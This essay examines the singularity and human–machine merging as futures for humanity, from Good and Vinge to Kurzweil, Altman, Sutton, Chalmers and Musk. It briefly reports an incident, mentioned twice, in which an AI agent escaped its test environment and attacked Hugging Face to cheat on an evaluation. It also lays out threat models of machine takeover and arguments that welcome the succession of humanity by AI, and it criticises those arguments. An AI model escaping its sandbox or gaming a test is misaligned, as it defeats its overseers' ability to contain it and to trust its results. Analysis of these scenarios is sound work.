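# The singularity and human–machine symbiosis as futures for humanity: the arguments, who would benefit and who would be governed

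## Where the two ideas come from and what the terms mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes so fast that human affairs cannot go on, or be predicted, as before. Human–machine symbiosis is a close working association in which people and machines each do what the other does less well, while staying distinct. Merging joins a person and a machine so closely that they form one mind or one agent. All three ideas concern a world with machines more capable than people. Vernor Vinge, who made the word "singularity" famous, counted closer union with computers among the ways a singularity might arrive, whereas popular accounts tend to treat symbiosis or merging as the human answer to it.

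### From Butler to Vinge

Fear of mechanical successors predates the computer. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors in their machines, and recommended destroying every machine. Muehlhauser (2012) lists this first in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Succession is the modern term for the replacement of humanity by machines that people regard as its descendants, and some who use the term now approve of the idea.

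The term "singularity" comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who turned late in life to the theory of computing machines and automata and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines when he describes the conversation. He reports it without quotation marks, and it isn't clear which of the two men chose the word.

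Von Neumann had come near that missing part in lectures of 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, but that those above it could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people soon after they got started, and at some stage to take control.

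The statistician I. J. Good developed the idea into a full argument. In a first version, from 1959, he already thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the hard part must be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and spent only about a million of them on the human form. Building the equivalent of a baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively after that, meaning far faster than it ever had. He saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve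 itself instead, for example by getting bigger. His guess for the date was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

The version that later writers quote came a few years afterwards, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many of them date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It defines such a machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to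 tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to omit that condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose reconstruction of the argument is the most careful, ends his quotation of the passage just before it.

The argument in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) depends on a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine can design something better than the best machine people could design. If people designed it, it can therefore design something better than itself, and by the same reasoning so can the next one. This loop, in which AI helps make its own more capable successors, is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in AI ability that the loop might cause. Its expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers requires such a system to be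 at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Good's reasoning leaves open how long each round of the loop would take and how much it would gain. The generation time is the time from one AI system to its successor. Researchers describe the gains with a number, r, which stands for the returns to research effort. Once AI does the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) concluded that even small increasing returns tended to produce radical growth in the models of the time.

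Vinge worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the term, in its present sense, to a piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This mattered to him as a writer because an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

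Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored, he presented the essay that spread the idea, with the subtitle "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His reason for expecting speed is an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works. People can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran the what-ifs faster still would open up a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and among the things they would work on is the making of smarter minds. Vinge lists four ways of getting there:

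1. Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one could fairly call the users superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological improvements to the human intellect.

Two routes to the singularity join people to machines: networks that wake up along with their users, and interfaces that make their users superhuman. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification, meaning the use of tools, networks and interfaces to increase people's intellectual abilities rather than building independent machine minds. He thought it was very likely the easier road, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. The projects he proposed included mixed human–computer teams at chess tournaments and "human/computer symbiosis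 in art". He had hoped it would also be the safer road but ended up unsure, partly because a reviewer of the draft pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

Vinge thought union with machines could cause a singularity, but other writers treat it as a way for people to keep up with one. According to Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computer hardware to improve exponentially until AI overtook people, who could then match it only by merging with machines. Chalmers, who lists four options for humans in a world with superintelligence, treats merging in much the same way.

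In the abstract of his essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. In the text, he added that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also described how the forecast could fail. If nobody could automate the design work, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines but no superhuman intelligence.

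As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left. Several other predicted dates have passed. Good first gave 1978, and later thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later disowned. Chalmers thought such dates relied too heavily on hardware when the bottleneck was software, because no one had come close to the right algorithms. In 2010 he gave human-level AI somewhat better than even odds before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, a forecast that may yet prove less accurate than Vinge's.

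### Three meanings of "singularity"

People who disagree about the singularity often have different claims in mind. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these claims into three schools.

The school of accelerating change holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so the pace of change keeps rising. The strong form of this view claims that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can use them to predict when AI will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. His 2005 definition of the singularity, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition does not require a mind smarter than a human one.

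Yudkowsky calls the claim about prediction the "event horizon" and credits it to Vinge. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same logic, nobody can foresee a future that smarter minds are making. The strong form of the claim, that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, goes too far, because someone who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

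Good and Yudkowsky claim that there would be an intelligence explosion. It would work like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement in intelligence triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

The three claims support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. The forecaster is also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace after machines take it over, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

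Vinge doesn't fit neatly into Yudkowsky's category for him. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that unknowability was the part he shared with von Neumann, but that the fundamental reason for a singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human. In his account, greater-than-human intelligence is the cause and unknowability is the effect. An intelligence explosion is one way of getting from the cause to the effect, but the explosion and the singularity could each happen without the other. Human engineers might build superintelligence with little help from the loop, and the loop might run slowly enough for people to follow what was happening. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the explosion itself. He sets aside the strict mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, because physical limits would prevent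 that.

### Four degrees of closeness

"Symbiosis" and "merging" are equally vague, so it helps to ask how closely the person and the machine are joined. With a tool, the person sets the problem and the machine does the routine work, as in the symbolic mathematics programs that Vinge mentions. A working partner contributes more. Vinge complained that the decision-support programs of his day behaved too much like oracles, and he wanted users to guide the program as much as it informed them. "Symbiosis" refers to this kind of partnership, and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider applied the word to people and computers in 1960.

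An implanted link, a form of brain–computer interface, is closer still. Such an interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Vinge thought in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but adding such a channel alongside the brain's existing pathways looked vastly harder to him. Uploading, the furthest step, means copying or transferring the organisation of a brain to a computer so that the mind runs there. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes doing this by gradually replacing the parts of the brain, or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer.

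A person and a machine merge when they come to think and act as one. Surgery alone does not achieve this, since a patient who moves a cursor with an implanted electrode is still using a tool. The boundary between using a machine and merging with it may not be sharp. Good made the same point about machines in 1962, when he remarked that with tight enough communication between them, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Vinge wondered whether people might one day tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. If an upload is not the person whose brain was scanned, then uploading is succession rather than merger.

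### What AI can do in December 2026

None of these writers could draw on machines like today's. AI can now settle mathematical questions that defeated people for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has solved since September. The work began as a partnership. In the announcement,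 quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the project to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is less clear how far such skill extends beyond mathematics and programming. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

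Skill at proofs does not make an AI superintelligent, since superintelligence would have to cover nearly all intellectual work. Good's argument, though, depends less on breadth than on skill at designing better machines. Yudkowsky reacted to the proof, in a comment thezvi also quotes, by saying that the methods behind it should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI likewise compares the proof to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but treats faster AI progress in the coming months as a possibility that nobody can yet confirm.

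## The case for welcoming a singularity

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity, does not expect an intelligence explosion. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden takeoff, Kurzweil said no. He expected progress to keep accelerating, but without an instant at which everything happens at once. The exchange appears in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, a collection of transcripts. Kurzweil bases his confidence on a trend he thinks is much older than AI.

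### Kurzweil's exponential trend

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters wrongly assume change will continue at its recent pace, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil put the figure at 20,000 because he thought the doubling was itself speeding up. By the same measure, he estimated that the twentieth century had brought only about 25 years of progress.

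Kurzweil gives two reasons for the trend. Technology, like evolution, uses the products of one stage to make the next. Also, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which adds a second layer of growth. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another. His evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows their speed per thousand dollars rising through five successive technologies, from mechanical devices to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of the five. He expected it to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

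*The Singularity has been postponed*, by the economist John Quiggin (2026), treats Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's forecast for AI. Kurzweil can answer that the trend has already outlived four technologies. His claim that the doubling speeds up is harder to defend. In 2001 he wrote that his chart curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, with the doubling time falling to one year, from three years in the period before 1950. In a Science Friday interview about a later book, he described "an absolutely straight line", which means a constant doubling time. In March 2025 he put the rise in computation per dollar since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, or one doubling about every eighteen months. That is enormous growth, but it is ordinary exponential growth. The chart also measures only the price of computation, whereas Kurzweil's conclusion is about progress in general, which has no agreed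 unit.

Kurzweil expects that by 2029 AI will match any human at anything that person can do. He expects the singularity by 2045, when people will have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold. Diamandis asked why the second step should take sixteen years. Kurzweil answered that human-level machines would help the way having more people does, but the singularity requires people to enlarge their own minds, with hardware far beyond today's brain implants.

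Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is easier to check than his 2045 one. He made it in 1999, and by his account most of the experts at a Stanford conference the following year thought human-level AI would take a century. He has never moved the date, so Quiggin's comparison of superhuman AI with fusion power, always said to be twenty years away, does not fit him. With three years left, the forecast looks far less eccentric than it did. AI's recent results in mathematics support it, but Kurzweil's standard covers every field, including those where computers cannot check the answers. It is less clear what the 2045 forecast predicts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes Kurzweil as promising a billionfold increase, but in a podcast summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he defined the singularity as a thousandfold increase and expected it within ten years.

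### Altman's gradual version

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the takeoff had started and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". People marvel at a new ability, get used to it and then expect it. An exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point, so Altman thinks that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". Kurzweil agrees that the curve is smooth, but he thinks progress will eventually become too fast for people with unenhanced minds to follow. Altman expects people to adapt to almost anything. He also expects the merge with machines, which he discussed in an earlier essay, to happen slowly.

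In Altman's account, several feedback loops drive the process. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The economic value of AI pays for more data centres. Later, once people have built the first million robots, those robots might mine, drive lorries and run the factories that make more robots and chips. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity.

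Altman forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach novel insights, and AI's mathematical results this year have borne that out. He forecast that robots able to do real-world tasks would arrive in 2027. He also wrote that scientists were already two or three times more productive with AI, but this figure was self-reported, and people can misjudge their own speed.

In July 2026, Sam Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside an incident from the previous week, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group replied that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing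 a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman and Jackson partly disagree about what "singularity" means. If it arrives gradually while daily life looks normal, then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, anyone can treat each new capability as further evidence of it. A singularity in that sense is easy to welcome because doing so commits a person to very little.

### The promised goods

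Kurzweil and Altman promise better medicine, faster science and material plenty. Kurzweil expects AI to simulate biology well enough to test billions of molecules and find treatments for nearly every disease, and for ageing. By about 2032 he expects "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy each year. He estimates that people who look after themselves now gain up to four months a year. That is close to the historical average, since life expectancy has risen from about 40 in 1900 to nearly 80. But much of the past gain came from keeping children alive, which does nothing to slow ageing, and nobody could find out by 2032 whether a treatment adds decades to a life.

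Altman suggests that a decade's research might take a year, or a month, and imagines solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next. He argues that ideas and energy have always limited human progress, and that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Kurzweil expects the falling cost of information technology to spread to housing and clothing, and everyone to be wealthy by today's standards, though he calls it "really unclear" how people will cope without jobs. Creating this wealth would not determine who receives it. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec proposes sharing it by lowering the pension age step by step until it reaches birth, so that industries run by robots support a retired human race.

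Vinge, who was far more worried than either man, thought that in the best outcome humans might become their own successors. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly and might even appear to be masters. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that superhuman intelligences would look to unenhanced people like "transcendent servants", and that serving those people would take only a trivial part of the intelligences' power. Vinge thought people might live for as long as the universe lasted, but he saw a difficulty even in that. A mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that grew enough might have little fellow feeling left for the person it had been.

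Altman's essay sets two conditions for a singularity to go well. People must first solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They must then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is therefore not quite fair when it complains that the essay makes AI "all upside". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more damaging criticism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that the essay reassures readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. Altman gives no reason to think that anyone will solve alignment in time, so his essay describes what people could gain from a singularity that went well but leaves open how likely that is.

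### The argument that nobody can stop it

Some people welcome a singularity partly because they think resistance is useless. Vinge gave the argument in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. It is technically possible to create greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. The advantage is so compelling that if some governments forbid an advance, somebody else will pursue it.
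4. So a ban only ensures that others get there first, and if a singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than unrestrained versions, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He admitted that the first premise might be false.

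The third premise is false as a general rule, because governments have held back technologies with obvious military value. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, and although the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a vast programme, most states never built one. Eight decades after Hiroshima, fewer than a dozen states have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no proven case of a cloned person. Vinge's argument predicts that someone will get there first, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist did when he announced the birth of gene-edited babies, but a court sent him to prison and no country rushed to copy him.

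Defenders of the argument reply that AI differs from nuclear weapons and human cloning. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which comes from plants that inspectors can look for. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing. Cloning a person would bring a state no advantage, whereas every army, ministry and company has a use for capable AI. The reply is right about models that already exist. But each new model must first be trained, and Altman's own essay describes an ever larger programme of building data centres to do this. These sites are expensive and hard to hide, so governments would find it easier to hold back new models than to recall existing ones.

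Vinge's own account also creates a problem for the second premise. He wrote that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the state that takes the last step in the race gains no advantage from it. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if its rivals carried on. The race continues only if competitors doubt the danger or cannot tell which profitable step is the last. Both seem likely enough, but neither is inevitable.

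Events in September 2026 gave some support to each side. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading AI companies to slow down, but warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call and that President Trump dismissed it as a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China. Wright objects that people who say "if we don't, they will" take for granted that superintelligence is coming. The episode suggests that even the people racing to build AI would like to slow down, but do not trust one another or their rivals abroad to do the same. Rivals have sometimes overcome such distrust by making agreements that each side could verify the other was keeping.

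Even if the argument is sound, it gives no one a reason to welcome a singularity. Vinge said he would be more comfortable watching it from a thousand years away than from twenty. He also thought people could still shape the conditions in which it began.

### Machines as descendants

A few people would welcome the singularity even if humanity did not outlast it. Wright recounts that in 1987 Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". A year later, in *Mind Children*, Moravec described a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought culture now evolves much faster than genes do, so what people pass on through their inventions could matter more than what they pass on biologically. In *Robot* (Moravec 1999), he expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by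 2050. They would be "children of our minds" because they would grow out of human work, learn human skills and share human goals and values.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, is now the most prominent defender of succession. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation runs the world on behalf of a united humanity; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The first step adds a premise that Vinge left unstated, that nobody can enforce a ban on everyone. The last step is more doubtful, since the most intelligent people do not reliably end up in charge.

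Sutton thinks humanity's successors might be augmented humans as well as AI, and that people should feel good about them. He divides the history of the universe into the ages of dust, stars, planets and life, and says an age of designed beings is now beginning. People have always made intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how those beings work, but he expects them to understand the ones they design. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged his audience to embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that some outcomes could be bad, although NUS News reports that he called superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" on another occasion.

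The evidence about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is second-hand. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, relays the physicist Max Tegmark's account that at a party in 2015 Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk was suing OpenAI and gave the quarrel with Page as his reason for helping to found it. Two people therefore say that Page favoured digital life, but the remark about extinction rests on the word of Musk, who had an interest in winning the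 lawsuit. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, whom Landymore quotes, says that few people in the industry hold such views but that they occupy "stations of great influence".

By Musk's account, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans. The insult comes from animal ethics, and the serious argument behind it is that a life matters because of the mind that lives it, with its experiences, attachments and projects. If an alien had such a mind, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering because of its DNA. If machines could have minds like that, or richer ones, a future full of them could be worth as much as a human future, or more. Preferring humans simply because they are human would be the same kind of mistake as racism.

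This argument shows that machine minds could count as well as human ones, but not that they may replace them. Eight billion human minds keep whatever value they had, and people do not normally think it acceptable to kill one person to make room for a happier one. To conclude from equal value that human extinction is acceptable, a defender of succession must also assume that minds are interchangeable and only their total value matters. Sutton sometimes appeals to the point of view of the universe instead, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would be OK for humans to go if they were holding the universe back. Landymore finds a tension in treating humans as expendable while giving them a cosmic duty to build their replacements. It is also unclear where that duty comes from.

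The argument also depends on the machines being conscious. An AI could prove theorems and settle other planets while feeling nothing, and if only such AIs remained, nothing could go well or badly for anyone. Kurzweil, in TeamDay's summary, grants that no test can prove that something is conscious, and expects people to accept AIs as conscious within a few years of their acting that way. But a system trained on human writing might act conscious whether it was or not, so people could mistake an unconscious machine for a conscious one. Sutton worries about the opposite mistake. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. People can correct that mistake later by giving machines more freedom, but nobody could correct the first one after humanity had gone.

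Conscious successors might still care about nothing that people value. Moravec's case depends on machines that share human goals, so if nobody solves the alignment problem, the machines are not his descendants in the sense that made him proud. Patel pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them, even though they were kin. Sutton replied that most people already have little control over the world, that humanity's record is poor, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. He asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said that parents teach their children honesty without settling what morality is.

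Sutton likes to compare humanity's successors to children, and asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. But parents take on the risk mainly for themselves, whereas a company that builds humanity's successor imposes it on everyone alive. Sutton accepts that consent matters, and told Patel that change should be voluntary. But he starts his own argument from the fact that no organisation can speak for humanity as a whole. That makes consent very hard to get, because nobody could agree to succession on humanity's behalf.

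## The case for merging with machines in order to survive

Anyone who expects superintelligence but does not want to hand the future over to it has to find a place for people in the world that follows. Chalmers lists four possibilities (extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration) and arrives at integration by ruling out the other three.

### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers judges the options by self-interest, which rules out extinction. Under isolation, people would live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps with one or both groups in a virtual world. He expects many people to dislike this because it would be like a country shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people would share a world with the machines as the lesser party. He doubts this could work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he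 thinks it would make human lives much less significant. He would find inferiority more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but even then he would rather be their peer.

That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading them and enhancing the result. Chalmers thinks that to match the machines in the long run, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, because it is too slow. That is far more drastic than an implant, and it helps only if the person survives the change. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) favours adding to the brain over replacing parts of it, on the grounds that the brain's own limits matter less to an add-on. But an add-on would still leave the slow brain at the centre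 of the system.

Chalmers argues for merging by eliminating the alternatives, but people who lived in isolation or as inferiors would still be alive. He rejects those lives mainly because they would be narrow or diminished, so his argument supports merging as a way to live better. To show that people must merge in order to survive, the argument would also need the premise that the machines would not leave lesser beings in peace.

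### AI built from human minds

Chalmers's second argument concerns the values of the first superhuman systems. What he calls human-based AI consists of enhanced people or emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains. Such a system would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from, though other values might shift with circumstances. An emulation that wanted to preserve itself, for example, might come to care more about emulations than about people with bodies. The differences would grow if somebody made many copies of one person or adjusted a copy's values after starting it up. These systems would also inherit human faults, but people at least understand those faults well. Chalmers's first maxim for handling a singularity is therefore to build human-based AI first, if possible.

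This is a better argument than the argument by elimination, because it gives people who never merge a reason to want others to. But people have learned to live with human faults partly because nobody is much cleverer than everyone else, and because tyrants die. An emulated tyrant need not die, and could staff a whole government with copies of himself.

Chalmers also admitted that other kinds of AI might come first and that deterring work on them was probably unrealistic. So far he has been right, as today's leading systems are not emulations of anyone. They aren't wholly alien, though, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may have picked up some human values that way. But learning from human writing doesn't guarantee good behavior, since the agent that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test had done so too.

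### Altman's "one team"

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman added a threat that is missing from Chalmers's argument by elimination. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that everyone should want "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being. Otherwise people would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He thought superhuman AI would come unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that probably nobody could stop it.

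Altman defined a merge loosely. People might put electrodes in their brains, or they might all just become very close friends with a chatbot. He believed the merge had begun some years earlier, because phones already directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He admitted that he had trouble resisting the algorithms himself. In these examples, however, the technology steers people for the benefit of the company that built it. If this is what an early merge looks like, it weakens the case for going further.

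Altman's recent statements sound quite different. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". In the same post, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, reads the statement about tools as an attempt to calm a public worried about layoffs, and sets it beside what Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 about uploading his brain to the cloud: "I'd love that." A few days before the May post, in *Our principles* (Altman 2026), he had promised that AI would give people more capability and agency. In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026). They wrote that AI must stay under human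 control, that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role would be to decide what is worth doing.

The 2017 essay offered two futures: people merge with machines or fade away. The 2026 plan describes a third, in which people stay separate from much more capable machines and remain in charge of them. Altman could say that the two are consistent, because if friendship with a chatbot counts as merging, so does using a tool that augments people. He has not given up on the older idea, since he also co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain–computer interfaces, but he no longer presents merging in public as the only way to survive.

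### Musk's reasons for Neuralink

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and has given much the same reason for it ever since. Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют* collects his statements. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, he said the main problem was the speed of the connection between the brain and the digital version of oneself, especially for output. He said a fast enough interface could bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and might solve the problem of controlling AI. Musk says "symbiosis", but he means something closer to merging as defined here.

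In a 2018 interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* excerpts, Musk compared the alternative to what happened when humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small corners of the world. He called this "one possible outcome for us". He hoped that Neuralink would spread intelligence widely enough to prevent a monopoly on it. The company does real medical work, which Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes as a stepping stone to this larger aim.

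By 2024 Musk was saying that a person's output, averaged over a whole day, is less than one bit per second, according to *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the fan site MuskWiki. A machine that talks to people at that rate would spend nearly all its time waiting for them. Musk repeated the safety argument under oath in April 2026. Roytburg reports that he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", and in the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* he says that achieving it would lead to an AI that is better for humanity. He does not explain in either report why a faster connection would improve the AI's aims. It would let people tell a machine more quickly what they want, but that helps only if the machine already acts on what people tell it.

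### The argument step by step

*AI as IA* (2025) calls Musk's reasoning standard: AI will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. Chalmers, Altman and Musk differ in emphasis, but the argument they share looks like this:

1. Superintelligence is coming, and nobody can prevent it for long.
2. If it stays separate from people, it will come into conflict with them and win, or at best keep them as dependants.
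3. People have no other acceptable way of living in a world that contains it.
4. People can merge with machines early enough to make a difference.
5. The human part of a merged being would still steer it.
6. So people should merge with machines.

### Is conflict unavoidable?

Altman's claim about rival species is too strong. Evolution made animals competitive because the ones that did not compete left fewer descendants, but an AI gets its aims from training, and nobody has to train it to want dominance. The argument doesn't need that claim, though. An indifferent AI would be dangerous enough, because almost any large project needs energy, space and materials. People drove gorillas into small habitats because they wanted the land for something else, not because they saw them as rivals. Similarly, Chalmers would not expect people to survive in the long run if a powerful AI valued scientific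 progress and was neutral about human existence.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Chalmers cites, thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values, since people already live peacefully among strangers whose values they reject. Chalmers replies that a far more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Who is right probably depends on how many such systems there are. Many AIs of roughly equal power might have their own reasons to uphold property rights and contracts, and the same rules might protect people, whereas a single system far more powerful than the rest would not need those rules.

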